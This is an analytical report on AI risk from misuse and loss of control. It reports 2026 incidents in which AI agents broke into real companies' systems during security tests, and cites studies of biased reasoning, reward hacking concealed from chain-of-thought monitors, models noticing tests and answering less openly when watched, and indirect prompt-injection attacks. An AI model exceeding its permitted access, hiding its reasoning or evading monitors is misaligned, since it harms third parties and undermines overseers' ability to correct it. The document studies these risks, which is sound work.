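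McKerchar's argument is strong as advice to defenders. The Claude models got in mainly through weak passwords and other basic faults, and a properly sealed test would have prevented all four incidents. But the argument does not address how the same models would behave in a job that requires internet access.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when it could cause harm.

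The evidence for bias is clearest in Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet in its written reasoning. It was therefore able to recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so during the task.

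When researchers added signs of a real system to one set of replays, the share in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when an inserted message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

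Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it interacted with the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

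These replays show that both explanations are partly right. The behaviour changed when researchers gave the same model different instructions, so the set-up mattered. It also changed when they put a different model in the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it held back in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours on the network.

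Anthropic also built a new simulated exercise in which a model could succeed only by going beyond the permitted systems. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how often any of them would attack a real company.

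Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and misalignment helps here. The false statement that Claude was offline came from outside the model, like the damaged power line that no record mentioned. If the model had received no other information, the attacks would have been mistakes. But Mythos 5 explained away a great deal of evidence that the statement was false, so its case is more like that of the grid agent that had learned to skip the inspector's warnings. Gemini's case may be closer to a mistake, since the model reportedly stopped when it recognised the real companies, but Google has released too little detail to be sure.

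Anthropic could not find a single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it identified a training decision that probably contributed. It had prepared some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle kept the model from finishing, and the model earned a reward only by accepting this. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version trained without them, which staff found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained version of the model with a wider set of such tasks. It scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

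Two other cases fit the configuration explanation less well. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, rather than using a connection left open by accident, and then entered Hugging Face's systems. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. One agent in those tests invented online identities to pressure a person to approve malicious code. In both cases, the testers had asked for hacking and reduced the usual safeguards, but had not asked for these actions.

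Anthropic is judging its own models, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Its September findings are more credible because they are less flattering than its first account. METR had also agreed to investigate independently, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

### How much control people lost

The break-ins are mixed evidence on whether people could still direct, correct and stop the models. In the four Claude runs that Anthropic describes in most detail, nobody stopped the model. Each run ended because it reached a time or text limit, a server stopped responding, or the model ended it. Anthropic could have stopped any of them, but it did not know there was anything to stop, and it found the January case only after about seven months. It later calculated that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although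 others would have caught it.

In these cases, people regained control after they discovered the problem. Anthropic halted all its security tests the day it first saw signs of the problem, and its newer models behaved better in most of the replays. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. A loss of control would be lasting if people could no longer correct a problem after discovering it, for example because a system had copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach or had learned to hide what it was doing.

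Anthropic found no sign of this. Each Claude model worked alone, pursued only the task it had been given and did not try to hide what it had done. However, when researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when they described the question as private. Anthropic considers the effect small, but a model that answers less openly when it expects its operators to read the reply is harder to correct.

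Russell sees the danger as more advanced than the word "contained" suggests. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (November 2026) takes its title from his warning about agents and reports that he asked who will stay in control as they become more autonomous. The newspaper suggests that the answer may be nobody, and cites the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as cases in which agents had already exceeded their limits. The incidents support Russell's question better than the newspaper's answer, because they show that developers can lose track of what an agent is doing for hours and fail to notice for months, but in every case the developers could still change the system afterwards.

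Hassabis took a position between Russell and the sceptics at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) both quote him calling the hacking incidents "early warning shots". The latter also quotes him as saying that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". He thought they could become major in the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026), an AFP report, gives the same period.

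This was more specific than anything he is known to have said about control in Delhi, where he spoke only of systems that might do unintended things. He had used the same image in May, when he told Axios that the power of Anthropic's Mythos had been "a good warning shot across the bow". He was referring then to what the model could do and how unprepared governments and businesses were, rather than, as in Dublin, to what agents had already done without anyone asking them to. Also in May, he described the coming year of agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for more powerful systems.

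His forecast depends on harm per incident growing faster than incidents become rarer. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 2.5 times less often than Mythos 5. If a future model improved by the same factor but did ten times as much damage per incident, the expected harm per run would still be four times as high. Companies are also likely to run many more agents, which would raise the total further. The tenfold increase is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real figure. But the Claude models did their damage with basic hacking techniques, and later models will have better ones.

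## How Google tries to keep agentic systems under control

Most defences against misuse work by finding a person with a harmful aim, but an agent can cause harm when no such person is involved. In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems while Irregular was running a security test of the model, so Google had no hostile account to close. If an agent repairing an online shop switches off the fraud checks, the owner's request and history are both innocent. Banning the owner would also leave the same model working for every other customer.

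A few defences help against both risks. Securing a model's parameters, for example, protects against theft and, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The framework otherwise lists different measures for each risk. Measures against misuse include account moderation, user verification and fixing weaknesses that let people get around a model's refusals. Those against misalignment include limits on what a model can do, monitoring, auditing and further training.

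Google requires its misuse safeguards only when outsiders get access to a model, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. But trustworthy employees offer little protection if the model itself is misaligned. Google's misalignment safeguards also cover high-risk internal uses, such as employees using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research.

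### Training and testing

In Delhi, Hassabis said he wanted guardrails and monitoring partly "to understand more deeply what these systems are capable of", according to the transcript in Digital Watch. Google's measures likewise combine research with guardrails.

Google first tries to control agents through training, using the same methods that teach Gemini to refuse harmful requests. A rater who notices the disabled fraud checks will mark the agent down, but one who sees only that customers can pay again will reward it. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that is too long or difficult to check alone, for example by criticising each other's answers. This helps only if the AI critic finds the flaw and the person understands the criticism.

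Testing before release shows whether training has worked, at least in the situations the testers thought of. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment that covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. The shop agent showed both specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, and overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for.

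Google also tests whether a model could deceive its developers if it were misaligned. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, concerns scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim the developer does not share. A scheming model would need situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about where and how it is running. It would also need stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The researchers argue that a model that fails tests of these abilities very likely cannot scheme successfully in real use, and they applied this argument to the Gemini models of the time.

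The argument has a practical advantage because developers don't have to determine the model's goals. But it stops working once a model passes the tests, after which developers need evidence about how the model behaves or how well they can contain it. A model with enough situational awareness might also recognise a test and behave differently, so reassuring results are hardest to trust in the most capable models.

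This is already a problem at Anthropic. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so especially often in tests of long unsupervised work and resistance to being shut down. Gemini's rate could be higher or lower. The institute concludes that testing before release cannot be the main means of control, and recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission to run them.

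Tests for scheming also miss a good deal of harmful behaviour. During Irregular's exercise, Gemini guessed a company's password, which required no hidden aim. A model that failed every test of its ability to act stealthily could still be reckless enough to do the same.

### Reading a model's workings and its reasoning

Interpretability research tries to understand a model from the numbers it computes internally, using methods such as the probes described earlier. To build a probe that detects false reports, researchers record the model's internal activity while it writes true and false reports, then train a small program to tell the recordings apart. They can then run the program on new reports, including those whose wording doesn't show whether they are true.

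Such a probe could expose the electricity agent that sent its control room a false figure. But if most of the false reports in its training examples were about costs, the probe might learn to detect mentions of costs instead of falsehood. A probe may also find nothing because nobody trained it to look for the right thing. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other defences. The framework does not list interpretability among its examples of measures against misalignment, though an audit could use it.

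Written reasoning is easier to read. Many models work through a problem in words, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitoring program can search this text for danger signs and alert a person or stop the agent. If the shop agent writes that the fraud checks are blocking its test payment and that it will turn them off, the monitor may be able to intervene before it does.

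Fast Company Middle East reports that in May 2026, three months after Delhi, Hassabis was considering which tools and monitoring systems all the leading laboratories should adopt. It gives chain-of-thought monitoring for signs of deception as one example. In his Delhi speech, he had referred only in general terms to "monitoring systems".

The method depends on the model writing down what matters, and training can undermine that. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which training put pressure on the reasoning itself (Argon report, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

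The two trends together are worse than either alone. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, taking the 26% rise as a rough guide, 126 at the end. The hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. Developers can therefore protect this kind of monitoring by not rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning.

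Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its written reasoning than any other model as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. The ability makes a clean-looking chain of thought weaker evidence, though it does not show that Gemini hides anything.

Developers could also give up readable reasoning for better performance. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) criticised OpenAI over a report that it was exploring a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. If such a technique gave OpenAI's models a clear advantage, Google would have a commercial reason to consider it too.

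### Permissions and human approval

Limits on an agent's permissions can be enforced without understanding the model, because ordinary software checks each action the agent attempts and blocks any that isn't permitted. Gemini Spark, the agent Google introduced in May 2026, connects only to apps the user has expressly authorised, and at launch it worked only with Google's own services. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that users should have "full control over what it has access to". He contrasted this with OpenClaw, which he considered too insecure for real work.

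A permission that allows good uses of a tool can also allow bad ones. If the shop's payment settings and fraud checks are on one page, an agent that can repair the settings can also disable the checks. The owner could give the agent read-only access, but would then have to make the repair personally. Permissions also fail if they are set up wrongly, as happened when Irregular's test gave Gemini internet access by mistake.

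*New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026) describes a roadmap that Google published in June for businesses that use agents. It gives them a way to oversee their agents and stop any that misbehave. The comparison with an insider is apt because a misbehaving agent, like a dishonest employee, does damage with access that the company gave it. Under this approach, a company can limit what an agent can reach without first deciding whether the agent is trustworthy.

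A person can approve or reject actions that are too useful to forbid but too dangerous to leave to the agent. For example, the agent can stop before a payment or a deletion and wait for a decision. This works best when few actions need approval and each is easy to understand. If 20 actions a day need approval and each takes a minute to review, the owner can manage. If 200 do, reviewing them takes more than three hours, and the owner will probably start accepting them without reading. The agent can also take a harmful action without review if nobody thought to require approval for it.

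Adding human approval to monitoring helps less if the monitor and the approver both rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and a human approver misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of harmful actions get past both. But if the approver reads an explanation that the agent wrote, the same text may mislead both, and as many as 20% could get through. An approver who can see the actual change to the shop's settings is a much better second check.

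### What the framework requires

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 17 April 2026, Google stopped treating misalignment as an exploratory area and combined it with AI research and development. Google reasoned that models able to speed up AI research could reduce society's ability to manage every other risk from AI.

The new version also added "tracked" levels for significant harm, below the critical levels for severe harm. The only threshold for a model's ability to escape oversight is a tracked one.

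| Threshold | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Google cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use; more safeguards if that risk is unacceptable |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A risk assessment with a safety case, and internal approval before external or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
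| Research automation (critical) | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | The same process; security level 4 recommended |

The security levels come from a RAND scale for protecting a model's parameters, where higher numbers mean stronger protection. The framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard that Google would add to high-risk internal uses after a model reaches the tracked level. The written policy therefore includes the kind of monitoring Hassabis prefers, but doesn't automatically require it when a model reaches that level.

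A model that was excellent at avoiding oversight but only moderately useful for AI research would reach no critical level, so Google would not have to write a safety case for it. Google can confirm the acceleration level only after progress has sped up. Its alert thresholds may give some warning of that, but the framework has no alert thresholds for the tracked levels.

Google keeps a great deal of discretion. It can accept a model at the tracked level without new safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards. It can continue developing the model without any of these safeguards, and it may settle for less than the recommended security if other companies don't protect similar models any better. Google acknowledges in the framework that assessments will often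 involve "some level of subjective analysis".

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes the update as an improvement overall, especially because of the tracked levels, but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. That criticism seems fair, because the framework leaves the final decision on a release to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying who sits on it or what happens if its members disagree.

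### What Google has reported about Gemini 4

Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would not release Gemini 4 Argon to the public for now and would give only limited access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Vetting users does more against misuse than against misalignment, because a misaligned model would behave the same way for a trustworthy customer. But a small release leaves fewer agents to monitor and means less damage if one goes wrong.

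*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The full safety report separates account enforcement from "AI control", researchers' term for measures meant to limit harm even if a model is misaligned. It also assesses loss of control separately from misuse, so Google now divides the risks much as Hassabis did.

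Google found that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, but that people remained involved and AI was not significantly accelerating the research from end to end. These findings imply that Argon was below both critical levels for research.

"End to end" is an important qualification. If writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70% as long, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers could hand over nearly all their coding and still be limited by experiments, computing time and their own decisions. The result is reassuring about the overall pace, but it does not measure how much unsupervised access agents have inside Google, which matters more for control.

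Google introduced a stronger model 15 days after the Argon post. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) emphasised the model's abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks, which make unintended behaviour more serious. Under the framework, models that come mainly from the same basic training run count as versions of one model. A later version needs a full new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. With releases this close together, a lot depends on how carefully Google makes that judgement.

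### Google's response to the break-ins

Since the Gemini break-ins, Google has described changes to its tests but not to how it trains Gemini. That is a reasonable first step if a faulty set-up caused the break-ins. Abdullahi (2026) also treats the case as a warning about containment, login details and test environments in *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*.

*Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (Terzo, 2026) reports that Google called Gemini's decision to stop a safety win. Stopping was better than carrying on, as some Claude models did, but it was the last defence left, and Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. To know whether Gemini would stop again, outsiders would need something like the replays that Anthropic published.

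Google learned of the break-ins in July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The framework would not have required an announcement, since under it Google aims only to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. But if such incidents are warning shots, as Hassabis later said, disclosure could have helped other developers learn from this one well before the press reported it in September.

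### How mature the measures are

Google's work against misuse is publicly documented, with named hacking groups, closed accounts and blocked malware. Attackers keep testing those defences, and Google learns from their attempts what to improve. It gets much less of this feedback on its work against misalignment, where most of the evidence comes from tests it designs itself. Permissions are an exception because they draw on decades of experience in computer security. Google can therefore be far more confident that Spark will not open an unconnected app than that it will use a connected one sensibly.

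The framework calls its basis "early and evolving research". It says Google uses RAND's security scale because nothing more useful exists, although the scale was not designed specifically for risks from misalignment and automated AI research. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that leading scientists "definitely wouldn't agree on a short list" of the checks that AI needs, because the science is not settled and progress is outpacing understanding.

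The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, along with finding ways to verify that a system works as specified. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It also finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Google's thresholds do not fill that gap because they measure what a model can do before an incident, not how far an incident has progressed.

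## Harms that fit both categories or neither

A single incident can involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose an AI agent that helps run an online shop reads customers' emails, and a thief sends one containing an instruction to forward last month's orders to an outside address. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one text and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. If it gets this wrong, it sends the thief the names and addresses of the shop's customers. Security researchers call this method indirect prompt injection.

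The thief intends the harm, so this is misuse. But defences against misuse mostly examine the user, who is a victim here. The thief doesn't need an account with the agent's developer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record.

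In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models this way, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants could see the model's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so these attacks may be harder in practice. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

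Safeguards against loss of control help here, although the agent has no harmful aim. The competition's organisers found that resistance to hijacking depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so developers can improve that resistance. The shop's owner can also forbid the agent to send order records outside the company. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google combines fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, with classifiers and training that teaches Gemini to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Google can change the fixed rules faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem" that engineers can solve permanently.

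Even with all these measures, the thief can try again, on this shop or another. Somebody also has to trace the thief, block the outside address and warn other shops. These tasks are closer to Google's work against hackers.

### Agents that exceed a criminal's orders, and insiders

Suppose an extortion gang tells an agent to copy a company's customer files. To get in, the agent breaks into a supplier's server and crashes it, which also shuts down a hospital the gang had never heard of. The theft is ordinary misuse, but the hospital's shutdown is also an unintended action, because neither the gang nor the developer wanted it.

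Criminals already give agents a lot of freedom. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group, apparently engaged in Russian espionage, whose agents tested whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from the accounts of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic does not report that these agents exceeded their orders, but people who check so little would be slow to notice if one did.

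The closest real examples of agents going too far are the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, although testers rather than criminals had ordered the hacking. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's anti-hacking filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so a safeguard against misuse could have prevented a failure of control. But the tests ran without those filters, and a gang could also run an open-weight model without them. How much harm the model did beyond the gang's orders would then depend on its own restraint.

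Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance about criminals who do give that instruction. Even an agent that did only what the gang ordered would steal the files.

A third kind of mixed case begins inside an AI company. An engineer could secretly add training examples that teach a model to weaken the security of any program it writes for one bank. This would look like misalignment to the bank, which asked for sound code and didn't get it, but a person planned it. Reviews of customer accounts would find nothing because the customers are innocent. Tests for hidden aims might expose the change, though an insider may know which tests the company runs. The company would also need controls on its own staff, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to the training data.

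If the company's leaders ordered the change, it would not even be misuse in the usual sense, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks AI companies fourth among those he fears could use powerful AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Such a promise would protect the public only if outsiders could check that the company kept it.

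### What Hassabis called the harder problem

Hassabis did not think solving the technical risks would be enough. At the symposium on 18 February, he said the effort also had to be international, and Metro Vaartha quotes him as adding that "the societal challenges of that may actually end up being the harder problem".

"That" could refer to the difficulty of getting countries to work together or, as the newspaper understood him, to AI's wider effects on society. He had also raised the wider effects in an earlier interview. Axios reported in February 2025 that he thought managing societal change would take effort even if the industry developed AI safely. On either reading of the Delhi remark, he expected a serious problem to remain after engineers had done their part.

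Some of the remaining harms come from ordinary errors by AI systems, which fit Bloomberg's version of Hassabis's second risk better than the BBC's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. They conclude that developers can reduce the failure rate, but not yet to the level that many high-stakes uses require. If an assistant gave harmful advice in one of every 100,000 answers and answered a billion questions a day, it would give 10,000 harmful answers a day, though hardly any would count as severe in Google DeepMind's sense.

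People also make mistakes, particularly when two organisations share a task. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular, which ran the tests behind several of the break-ins, had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Both sides could have acted in good faith and still left a gap in those safeguards.

AI can cause job losses without a bad actor or a faulty system. An AI agent that does a junior accountant's work correctly for an honest employer may still leave the accountant unemployed. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment, but they found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

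Amodei is far more worried. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, though he agreed in his essay that it was probably not doing so yet. He argues that earlier machines usually took over part of a job, which made the worker more productive at the rest. If a machine does 90% of the work, a person who does only the other 10% can produce ten times as much. Once machines did nearly everything on farms, people moved to factories. Amodei doubts that displaced workers will be able to move to new jobs this time, because AI is advancing faster and would also be good at many of those jobs. These are reasons to think past recoveries may be a poor guide, but they don't establish his timetable, which also depends on how quickly employers change the way they work.

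AI could also concentrate power in a few hands. Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and Amodei fears that AI could remove that need. Hassabis's term "bad actor" can cover a dictator, but it doesn't easily cover a company that grows very powerful by lawful means. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy in his day. According to Amodei, the same share would now be about $600 billion, and the richest person already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. Amodei worries that ordinary citizens will lose political influence if the economy no longer needs their work.

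In Delhi, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral raised a similar concern about a few companies dominating the market. He favoured open-source AI as a remedy, according to Digital Watch's summary of the leaders' session. Open-source AI could spread power more widely, but it would also make misuse harder to prevent. A government that considered only Hassabis's two risks might restrict open-weight models without weighing the effect on competition.

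### How competition can make careful people take risks

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

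Nobody misused the car, and calling the crash a technical accident leaves out why the brake was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm. They recommend also looking at structure, the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful decision more likely.

An example with invented figures shows how such incentives work. Two companies each decide whether to spend three months on extra safety testing. If both test, or neither does, each earns $500 million. If only one tests, it earns $300 million, and its rival, which gets to market first, earns $700 million. Each company earns $200 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $500 million each, the same as if both had tested. If skipping the tests gives each product a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the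 public faces an expected loss of $1 billion from the two products.

When the BBC asked Hassabis about slowing down, he described the same kind of problem by saying that his company was only one of many. A more cautious chief executive at one company would help less than a rule that also applied to its competitors.

### Losing influence without a rogue system

People could also lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%.

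That dependence weakens if AI does most of the work. A dockworkers' strike makes ships wait today, but it would cost the port's owner little if machines could run the port without them. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to faster competitors, so even managers who dislike the change have a reason to go along with it. The companies that benefit can spend their growing wealth on political influence, which makes the change harder to reverse.

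Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford basic necessities. The researchers conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and acknowledge that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents instead of one. Google's safeguards on a single model would therefore do little to prevent it.

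Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out most of how people would respond, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People can organise, protest and refuse to use a technology, and they may begin long before it is powerful enough to displace them. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a rumour about their bank cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology itself does.

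His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't remove the danger. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that resistance becomes harder as the economy needs people less. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people object while their work still matters, when a strike or an election can change the outcome. If they wait longer, they will have much less to bargain with. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept its answers too readily. That might delay objections, though the evidence concerns individuals, not whole societies.

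### How other classifications divide the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the organisers showcased at the Delhi summit, divides the risks into three groups, while Amodei's essay has five. The lists differ partly because they were written to answer different questions.

| Classification | Headings | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis in Delhi | Bad actors; loss of control | The risks he considers most serious |
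| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems |
| Amodei | Autonomy; misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects | Ways in which very powerful AI could endanger a society |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse; accidents; structure | Causes of harm, including those well before the last step |

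Bengio and colleagues classify mistakes and loss of control as malfunctions, and job losses and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. Their definition of loss of control is stricter than Hassabis's wording about unintended actions, because it requires a system to be outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. The break-ins of 2026 would not meet this definition.

The 2025 edition also counted market concentration, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as systemic risks, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The 2026 edition has no separate sections on these. Its writers limited it to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, where the evidence is most uncertain, and meant it to complement work on wider harms, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. The lack of separate sections is therefore not evidence that those harms have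 become less serious.

Amodei builds his list by imagining that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appears. He first asks whether they are hostile. If they are obedient, he asks whether terrorists could use them, and then whether a dictator or a company could use them to take over. If none of that happens, their peaceful work could still cause mass unemployment, and the rapid change could have other unforeseen effects. Most of his headings therefore describe a danger that would remain after the earlier ones were solved. He separates terrorists from powerful institutions because the defences differ. A model that refuses to help build a weapon may stop a terrorist, but a government that controls the model can train it not to refuse.

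Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective to the other two headings. They ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If not, the cause is probably structural. Google DeepMind later used nearly the same test for the last of its four areas. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked as their builders intended, but some historians think the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, and so contributed to the war.

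### Does a short list suit AI companies?

AI companies know how to work on misuse and loss of control by filtering requests, closing accounts, retraining models and monitoring agents. Critics can reasonably object that a government that adopts these two categories will rely on the companies for most of the remedies and pay less attention to the companies' growing power. Kulveit and colleagues offer some evidence of such an imbalance when they write that deliberate misuse and sudden takeover by misaligned systems have motivated most technical and policy work on existential risk from AI.

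The criticism describes the effect better than it describes Hassabis's motives. He said openly that the societal challenges might be harder, and BBC's *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss* presents his two threats as the main ones, not the only ones. Loss of control is also an awkward subject for a company whose own model broke into three others. Amodei has similar commercial interests, yet his list includes job losses and the power of AI companies. The companies also can't manage either of Hassabis's risks alone, since software users have to install fixes and laboratories have to check suspicious orders.

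Countries still trying to get access to AI may also have different priorities. Balaraman Ravindran, who moderated Hassabis's symposium session, told Carnegie India that opening with a tiny existential risk was the wrong approach where AI could improve basic health care and education. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he counts jobs as part of trust and safety. He also wants companies to measure how people in each country use AI, so that governments can see which jobs are changing. Neither of Hassabis's categories would lead anyone to collect that data.

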